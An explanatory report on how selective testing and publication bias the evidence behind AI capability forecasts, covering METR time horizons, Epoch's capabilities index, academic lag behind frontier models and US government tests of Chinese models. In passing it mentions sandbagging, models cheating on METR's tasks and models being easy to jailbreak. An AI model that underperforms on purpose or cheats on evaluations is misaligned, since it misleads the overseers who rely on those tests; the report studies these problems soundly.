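# Selective measurement and bias in the evidence behind AI capability forecasts

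## What do AI capability forecasts rest on, and how can selection bias them?

An AI capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, for example that by 2030 a model will complete a month of a programmer's work unaided. Forecasters mostly make these claims by extending a trend in test results. The results come from evaluators, meaning anyone who tests an AI model, whether its developer, a research institute, a government body, a public leaderboard or an academic group. Evaluators cannot test everything, so they choose which models and tasks to test, and someone then decides which results to publish. Selection bias occurs when the results a forecaster sees differ systematically from the missing ones. It skews the forecast, and collecting more results in the same way does not correct it.

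Benchmark scores make up most of the evidence behind AI capability forecasts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Academic groups, institutes and companies write benchmarks, and developers and leaderboard operators run models on them. The best models score close to the maximum within years or even months, and the harder benchmark that replaces the old one uses a different scale, so a single benchmark tracks long-run progress poorly.

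Two measures are meant to avoid this problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates a single score for each model from many benchmarks, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, gives the index's two fixed points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

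This evidence usually has gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would produce 6,802 scores. The paper had 1,324, about a fifth, even after it excluded every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Forecasters also use human-uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI model's help than without it. Developers, government institutes and academic groups run these trials, which cost much more per result than benchmark runs. Asking users costs less but gives much weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).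 Finally, forecasters use developers' own safety reports, chiefly the system cards published with new models. These reports contain tests for dangerous skills that outsiders often cannot repeat, and the developer decides what goes in.

### From one test to a forecast

METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. People soon used that figure to support a forecast about month-long work, making a series of choices to get from one to the other.

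Forecasts based on capability tests depend first on which models were chosen for testing. METR concentrates on public frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their date, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to skip some releases entirely. METR also chose which risk to focus on. Its tasks measure how much technical work a model can do on its own, so a forecaster who worries about biological weapons or mass persuasion learns almost nothing from them.

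METR combined 66 one-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, a collection of tasks named HCAST, and RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, objects that this selection left out kinds of work that models handle badly. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review.

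According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, mostly with the same scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It modified the scaffold slightly for two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-preview. Such details matter because phrasing, sampling settings and context can push a score consistently in one direction, rather than just adding random scatter, as Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position*. METR then fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of the time humans take on a task, and took the point where it crossed 50% as the model's time horizon. METR also had to choose the shape of that curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted 26 AIs on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.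 Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR published its result, but a developer that got the same number from an internal test could have withheld it because it looked weak next to a competitor's or looked alarming.

The last choice is which results to include in the trend. Ho and colleagues, for instance, fit their line only to models that set a new record at release. In METR's 2025 trend, the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from 50 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings, which would take about four and a half years at that rate. METR's paper used roughly this calculation to project that AI systems could automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the results carry over to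 real work.

The choice of which models to include can change a published estimate of AI progress. Anthropic tracks its own progress with the AECI, its version of the ECI. In the Haiku 5.5 system card, it estimated recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR reviewed Anthropic's data in autumn 2026 and estimated 1.9. According to Infobae, METR attributed the difference to including new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The 95% interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the change from 1.7 is small compared with the uncertainty.

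### Selection bias in a formula

Let Y be a system's score, and let S equal 1 if the forecaster sees that score and 0 if not. The mean of the visible scores is E[Y | S=1], which equals E[YS] / P(S=1). Subtracting the true mean E[Y] and putting both terms over P(S=1) leaves

**observed mean − true mean = Cov(Y, S) / P(S=1)**

The covariance is positive when higher scores are more likely to be visible, and negative when lower scores are. If visibility is unrelated to the score, the covariance and the bias are both zero, however few scores there are.

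In a hypothetical example, ten systems score 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Evaluators measure each of the top five with probability 0.8 and each of the bottom five with probability 0.2.

- The true mean is 55, and half of all scores become visible, so P(S=1) = 0.5.
- The top half averages 80 and the bottom half 30. E[YS] is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 35.
- The covariance is 35 − 55 × 0.5 = 7.5.
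- The bias is 7.5 / 0.5 = 15, and the expected observed mean is 70.

(With only ten systems the number of visible scores varies by chance, and the average over all possible draws comes to about 71. The formula is exact for a large population with the same proportions.)

Swapping the two probabilities lowers the observed mean to 40, which understates the true mean by the same amount. This could happen if evaluators had easy access to old, weak models and little access to the strongest ones, or if developers withheld high scores on tests of dangerous skills.

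Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, give an algebraically equivalent formula that separates the causes of the error: error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ. Here ρ is the correlation between a score and its visibility, f is the share of scores that are visible, and σ is the spread of the true scores. They use the 2016 US presidential election as an example. Survey data from 2.3 million potential voters gave a result no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400 people who all answer truthfully, because voting for Trump and being in the data had a correlation of about −0.005. In the ten-system example, ρ is about 0.52, roughly a hundred times larger in magnitude.

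### When the bias changes over time

Forecasters usually care more about how fast scores rise than about their level. If the selection rule stays the same, the measured rise can be correct even when every measured level is wrong. The table below extends the example to five years on a scale with no ceiling. The figures in brackets give the chance that a system in the top half is measured. The chance for a system in the bottom half is one minus that figure, so 0.8 for the top half means 0.2 for the bottom. Raising the top-half figure by 0.1 raises the observed mean by 5 points.

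| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean, steady progress | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
| Observed, constant rule | 70 (0.8) | 80 (0.8) | 90 (0.8) | 100 (0.8) | 110 (0.8) |
| Observed, rule tightens | 55 (0.5) | 65 (0.5) | 75 (0.5) | 90 (0.6) | 105 (0.7) |
| True mean, progress speeds up | 55 | 65 | 75 | 90 | 105 |
| Observed, rule loosens | 70 (0.8) | 80 (0.8) | 90 (0.8) | 100 (0.7) | 110 (0.6) |

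With a constant selection rule, both the true and the observed mean rise by 10 points a year. When evaluators increasingly favour strong systems from year 4 on, the observed gain rises to 15 points a year while the true gain stays at 10, so progress falsely appears to speed up by a factor of 1.5. In the bottom two rows, the reverse happens. True progress speeds up to 15 points a year, but evaluators measure more of the weaker systems at the same time, so the observed line stays straight.

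A forecaster would also observe the series 55, 65, 75, 90, 105 if progress had sped up and there were no selection. To tell the two histories apart, the forecaster has to know something about how the testing changed.

A constant rule avoids biasing the slope only if the spread of scores also stays constant. If the gaps between systems doubled, the same 0.8 and 0.2 would add 30 points instead of 15.

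Errors in the slope generally distort a forecast more than errors in the level. If selection doubled every horizon in METR's series, the projected date for month-long tasks would be one doubling time, or seven months, too early. Ho and colleagues cite a possible shift in the doubling time from seven months to four in METR's data during 2024. At four months, the 7.6 doublings to month-long tasks would take about two and a half years instead of four and a half, so it matters a good deal whether such a shift comes from the models or from the choice of what to test.

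### Why a result is missing

Whether an analyst can correct the bias depends on why results are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the gaps. Statisticians have since settled on three categories of missing data, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* (van Buuren) explains with everyday examples.

Results are *missing completely at random* if each has the same chance of being missing. A disk failure at a testing institute that wipes a random tenth of its scores would be a case. The forecaster loses precision, but the average is still right in expectation. (The name came later: Rubin's 1976 paper did not use it, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out.)

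*Missing at random* is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which the chance that a result is missing depends only on things the analyst observes. Suppose an institute tests 80% of models from large companies and 20% of models from start-ups, and within each group the score doesn't affect which models get tested. If the large companies' models are the top five of the ten systems in the earlier example, the plain average is still 70. But an analyst who knows which developer made each of the ten can average within the groups, get about 80 and 30, weight them equally and recover 55. Rubin showed that a likelihood or Bayesian analysis can ignore the process behind such gaps, provided that the parameters of that process are distinct from the ones under study. The analysis still has to account for company size, because the gaps are random only within each group.

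*Missing not at random* means that the chance of a result being missing depends on the result itself, even after the analyst has accounted for everything observable. For example, a developer might run ten benchmarks, see three low scores and publish only the other seven. Grouping the results by developer, date or model size does not remove this bias, because the hidden scores in every group are still lower than the published ones. Van Buuren recommends finding more data on the causes of the gaps, or working out how much the conclusion would change under various assumptions about them.

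The boundary between these last two categories depends on what the analyst knows. If the institute in the example published its scores without saying which models it had skipped, the analyst could no longer repair the same gaps.

### Errors that selection does not cause

When selection is the only problem, every published number is correct and the bias comes from which numbers are published, whereas other errors change the numbers themselves.

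Contamination means that information from the test influenced the model's development, most simply because the questions were in the training data. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) cites Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, whose score on the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. The paper treats contamination separately from cherry-picking, where researchers try several settings and report the favourable ones, and from the "file drawer", where negative results are never published. Cherry-picking and the file drawer are both forms of selection. The paper shows that such practices occur but does not estimate how common they are.

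Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, instead lowers a model's test score below what it could achieve. Publishing every result would remove selection bias, but it would not correct errors from contamination or sandbagging.

Noise is error with no preferred direction. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could establish its upper limit. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artifact. Adding harder tasks would narrow the interval. But noise becomes selection bias when someone runs a noisy test several times and publishes only the best run.

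## Which released models get tested?

Academic researchers publish thousands of tests of AI models every year, and most of them use a model that was no longer the best available. *Frontier Lag* measures how far behind the tested models were. It starts from 112,303 records in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, dated January 2022 to April 2026, that matched search terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". It keeps the 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task, for example in medicine or law, and reported a numerical result.

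Across the 12,668 papers whose model had an ECI score, the strongest model tested scored a median of 10.45 points below the best model available to the public on the test date. That gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In 17% of the papers, researchers tested the best available model.

### How large is the gap?

The estimated gap between the tested models and the frontier depends heavily on when the tests took place. Of 4,757 papers with searchable full text, only 18.4% gave a test date. For the rest, the estimate assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release day if that was later. If the tests actually took place earlier, the best models available at the time were weaker and the gap was smaller.

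| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Growth of the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The 746 papers that state their test date and have a scored model need no such assumption, and their median gap is only 3.52. This is close to the result for a one-year delay, so 180 days may be too short. But these papers are not a random sample. About 28% of medical papers give a test date, compared with only 5% of coding papers, and researchers who record the date may also take more care to use a current model. It is fairly certain that academic papers lag behind the frontier, but the typical lag could be a third of the headline figure.

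Where a paper's model was given only as "ChatGPT", it was taken to mean GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak candidate. The full text of 189 of these papers identified the exact model. The assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Correcting those papers left the overall median at 10.45. If every "ChatGPT" paper had used the best OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, the median would fall to 2.21.

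Under the main assumptions, the gap grows by 4.07 points a year, though not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. GPT-4 overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo as the most common model in early 2024, which probably explains the dip in 2024. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. The models in academic papers therefore improved by roughly 8.4 points a year, so a forecaster who relied on those papers would put the frontier's pace at about two thirds of its actual value.

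### Older models and cheaper models

*Frontier Lag* distinguishes temporal lag from tier lag. Temporal lag means that newer models had come out by the time of the test. Tier lag means that researchers tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. Testing GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o is an example. Faster publication would not reduce tier lag. Cost and lack of access are plausible causes, but *Frontier Lag* does not try to measure either.

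In the 4,014 papers where a stronger sibling existed, the median tier lag was 12.63 points. The lag had to be positive, because the sample included only those papers. The median also depends heavily on one release date. 2,588 of the papers compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54 points.

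The literature would mislead forecasters more if researchers who reported failures had tended to use weaker models than those who reported successes. The study tested for this "valence asymmetry" by comparing papers with negative and positive conclusions, adjusting for field, year and journal. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger, so the difference was not statistically significant. The asymmetry appeared in two of the 14 versions of the test, one restricted to 2024 and one to journals, but the study did not correct for multiple tests. The main interval is narrow enough to make a large average difference unlikely.

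### When a result about one model becomes a result about "AI"

A result can be correct even if the model tested is old. A paper that finds GPT-4o mini unreliable at diagnosis, for example, may be entirely right about that model. Newer models might overturn some of these papers' conclusions, but nobody knows how many, because the study reran none of their tests.

The paper estimates that 52.5% of abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested. The odds of this rise by about 23% with each year of publication. A forecaster who reads only abstracts may mistake one weak model's failure for a limit of the whole technology.

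The authors propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make such results easier to place. It asks for the exact model version, the test dates, the reason for choosing that tier, the reasoning settings, the tools, the prompts and the number of runs, among other things. Under the proposal, journals would reject a paper without review if it lacked any of three core items:

- the exact version of the model
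- whether the paper makes a claim about the frontier or only about models of that tier
- whether reasoning mode was on, for models that have one

These would take about two sentences in a typical paper. The core leaves out the test date, although missing dates cause much of the uncertainty in the authors' estimate. A separate specification for the checklist has a different rejection rule, based on the version and the date, and the authors have not yet reconciled the two. A checklist also cannot get stronger models tested, so the authors suggest that research funders pay for access to them.

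### Evaluators who aim for the frontier

METR focuses on public frontier models, so its results rarely include the cheap or old models common in academic papers. Access also affects which models it covers in depth. Between March 2023 and September 2026, METR published 15 capability reports on particular models, 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, and METR wrote those without company involvement. None of the 15 was about a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although METR's time-horizon chart covers more models than these reports do. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it access and the tokens needed to run their models. A thorough report is harder and more expensive to produce when a developer offers neither.

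Epoch AI can score a model in its index only after someone has run the model on enough benchmarks. It runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards. According to *Frontier Lag*, the April 2026 edition of the index drew on about 165 models at or near the frontier. That edition still had no score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

Uneven retesting can also bias the slope. After models with a reasoning mode appeared, Epoch's data gained new runs on the benchmarks where reasoning matters most, but not all older models got a comparable retest. The index may therefore score some older models too low, which would make progress since then look faster than it was.

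### Trends drawn only through record-setters

Ho and colleagues draw their trend line only through record-setting models, which makes sense if the question is what the best model can do. The line lies above the average model by design, and releasing many small, cheap models doesn't lower it. If the best and average models improve at the same rate, a trend line for the average models has the same slope.

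A trend line fitted only to record-setting models can miss a slowdown. Suppose models set records of 100, 105, 110 and 115 points at six-month intervals, so the line rises 10 points a year. Over the next year, developers release five more models, and none beats 115. Because the fit excludes all five, the line doesn't change, and by the end of that year it predicts 125 while the best model still scores 115. A forecaster can guard against this by plotting the best score to date each month, because that curve goes flat as soon as the records stop.

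Skipping models causes a different error. If evaluators never test the first model to reach 110, the line passes through the next tested model to reach that level, perhaps four months later. If they miss more of the recent record-setters than earlier ones, because the newest models cost more to run or developers restrict access, the line is also too flat and progress appears to slow. Measurement error instead makes the line too high, since a model with a lucky score is more likely to count as a record.

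### US government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, attributes the choice to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The announcement does not explain why CAISI picked those four American models.

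The software developer Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited such criticism by presenting the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But a political motive does not make the measurements wrong, and the main security findings were about how easily attackers could hijack or jailbreak the models, so the absence of backdoors has little bearing on them. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI described the results as preliminary and said that its measurements had known methodological limitations.

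The choice of comparators is easier to check than the motive, and it can greatly change the size of the measured gap. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, against three of the same four American models. Kimi scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, which put it 33.5 percentage points behind GPT-5 but only 6.9 behind Opus 4. CAISI described both American models as older. Since the newest American models would presumably have done at least as well, the results support CAISI's conclusion that Kimi trailed the American frontier on cyber and software tasks, but they don't show how large the gap to that frontier was.

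CAISI (2026) gave more detail about its choices when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier. To get there, CAISI assigned each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fitted them to the test results on the assumption that

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))**

It then rescaled the abilities so that each 200-point increase means roughly three times the odds of solving a task, and drew trend lines through frontier models only. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means it had more than 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. Yet GPT-5.4 mini, also American, scored only 749. The eight-month gap is between the two countries' best models, and many American models would also lag behind the American frontier.

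V4 was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look weak. But it still chose which five fields to cover and weighted them equally, and different weights could give a different lag.

The choice of comparison model also affects findings about cost. In 2025 NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, based on one American model that achieved similar performance for 35% less on average. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI stated that it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. It would probably have looked cheaper still next to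 the American models that CAISI excluded for their price.

Timing also affects the measured lag. CAISI has tended to test Chinese models soon after release, when their lag is smallest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February in cyber tasks, a lag of four. DeepSeek V4 had come out in late April with a lag of eight months. If no stronger Chinese model appeared in between, the overall lag would have grown to about ten months by mid-June, then dropped to six when GLM-5.2 was released. The average lag over the whole period would be higher than the release-day figures suggest.

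Models tested so early may also get fewer tests. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploiting flaws in one piece of browser software, while every other model's score rested on more tasks from more areas. They therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval, which accounts for the small number of tasks but not for the possibility that the model is unusually good or bad at that one kind of hacking.

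## Which tasks get tested, and under what conditions?

A model's score depends on which tasks it gets, because it can fail one task and easily finish another that takes a person just as long. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, its success rate in that range was about 50%. With twice as many tasks of the kind it always failed, the rate would have been about 38%.

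The conditions of a test can matter even more than the choice of tasks. In June 2026, METR's estimate for one model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

### How METR chooses and times its tasks

METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It designs them to be self-contained, with precise instructions and a result that a program can mark as right or wrong. The suite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. The new suite has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

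To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so most of them depend on estimates.

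Leaving out failed human attempts tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one person finishes a task in 2 hours, another in 4, and a third gives up. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.8 hours. If the third person would have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean of all three would be 5 hours. A model that solves this task gets credit for 2.8 hours of work instead of 5, so its estimated time horizon is too short.

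METR's testers also know less about each task than someone who works on the project every day, which has the opposite effect. METR suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, and believes its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. A forecaster who applies the horizon to an experienced employee's work will therefore expect too much of the model. There is no reason to think these two errors cancel out.

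### From task results to a time horizon

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, so that it can choose a scaffold and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

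**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours if β is 1 and about 70 minutes if β is 0.6.

The fit needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, and METR has few long ones, so the 5-to-66-hour interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided. The upper end is 5.5 times the 12-hour estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower end. Lee reports that METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

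Adding more long tasks makes the estimates less uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite to 2.3 times with the expanded suite in Time Horizon 1.1. But in its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. On the same day, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The Mythos value is censored, meaning the test can only place it above a limit. Some statistical methods can treat such a value as a lower bound, but a forecaster who enters it as exactly 16 hours may make recent progress look slower than it was.

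In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that Mythos exhausted the suite only at the "arbitrary" level of 50% success, and that plenty of room would remain at 80% and more at 95%. He is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability. METR stops at 80% partly because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It also finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the trends at higher success levels to be similar.

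### Work that a program cannot mark

METR relies on automatic scoring, which excludes most work whose quality is a matter of judgement. This probably makes models look better than they would on ordinary work. In the original study, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the result as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

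One of Nathan Witkin's main objections in *Against the METR graph* is that METR's tasks differ systematically from real ones. According to METR's own list of differences, which he quotes, none of the tasks involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

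METR concedes much of this. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, with different absolute horizons, which is some evidence that the trend extends beyond software. But tests in other fields can share the bias if they also need answers that a program can check. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a co-author of METR's original paper has explained why he thinks its central findings withstand criticism of the method.

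Models may be improving more slowly on the excluded work than on the work METR tests, in which case Witkin's objection would apply to the trend in the horizon as well as its level. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer, so models may be improving fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

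Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the same speedup may not have occurred in work whose results are harder to check. It found no speedup on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed one.

Models with high benchmark scores can also fail at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. However, this kind of pass-or-fail result doesn't measure the rate of progress, because a model that just misses the standard gets the same result as one that falls far short.

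### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement to METR's selection. The longer tasks extend the range of the chart. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting from The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He puts the new doubling time at 3.6 months, compared with roughly four months on the original chart. That is about a tenfold increase per year instead of an eightfold one, so the new tasks changed the trend only a little.

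The human times for the added tasks are less certain because they are estimates, according to Newsroom America. If week-long tasks were estimated at twice their true length, the newest models' horizons could be up to twice as long as they should be, while older models' horizons would hardly change, so the trend would look too steep. METR's update includes an appendix with diagnostics for the time horizon. Fithian had recommended in October reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

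The models did much worse on the judgement tasks. They failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a related test in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. That evaluation ran five tasks over ten business days, and one task used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The choice of each task matters far more in a set of five than in a suite of 228.

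Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests. They fill a gap in the older suite, but a forecaster can't yet draw a trend from their results. When every model's evaluation designs count as useless, the result is censored from below, as the Mythos result was from above, so models could be improving quickly at this task and still score zero.

### How much do errors in the human times matter?

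Witkin also criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people to time its tasks. An independent reanalysis from 29 November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), gives some idea of how much this could distort METR's results. METR's method treats the human time for each task as exactly known, while the reanalysis carried the uncertainty about those times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The author published the code, nearly all of which an AI wrote.

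The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

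If horizons double every four months, raising all of them by 28% to 47% would mean that models reached each level about six to ten weeks earlier than METR's chart shows. Raising them by a factor of 2.3 would move the dates nearly five months earlier. These are modest changes to a forecast that covers several years. Witkin's criticism of the human sample is therefore a much stronger objection to METR's individual figures than to its trend.

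One important exception is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for data on it. Suppose a typical professional needs 1 hour for one task and 16 hours for another, but METR gives the long task to someone who finishes it in 8. If models take 16 months to get from the short task to the long one, their true horizon has doubled four times, once every 4 months. METR would see three doublings, one every 5.3 months, and would understate the pace of progress. METR says that its software testers had more experience than those in machine learning and cybersecurity, so testers' strength varies at least between fields.

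### Does the trend hold inside AI companies?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the trend with records of how AI companies use their own models. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He then estimates METR's 80% horizon from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that it doubles with every five ECI points. The resulting horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

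Part of this gap comes from the definition of task length. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. Naam's figure also depends on the ECI rule still holding for models stronger than those METR measured.

A constant 33-fold gap would only push the forecast dates back by about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing, citing OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

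OpenAI's published success rates suggest that this depends on the choice of 80%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the two rates for each month, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these rough horizons:

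| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

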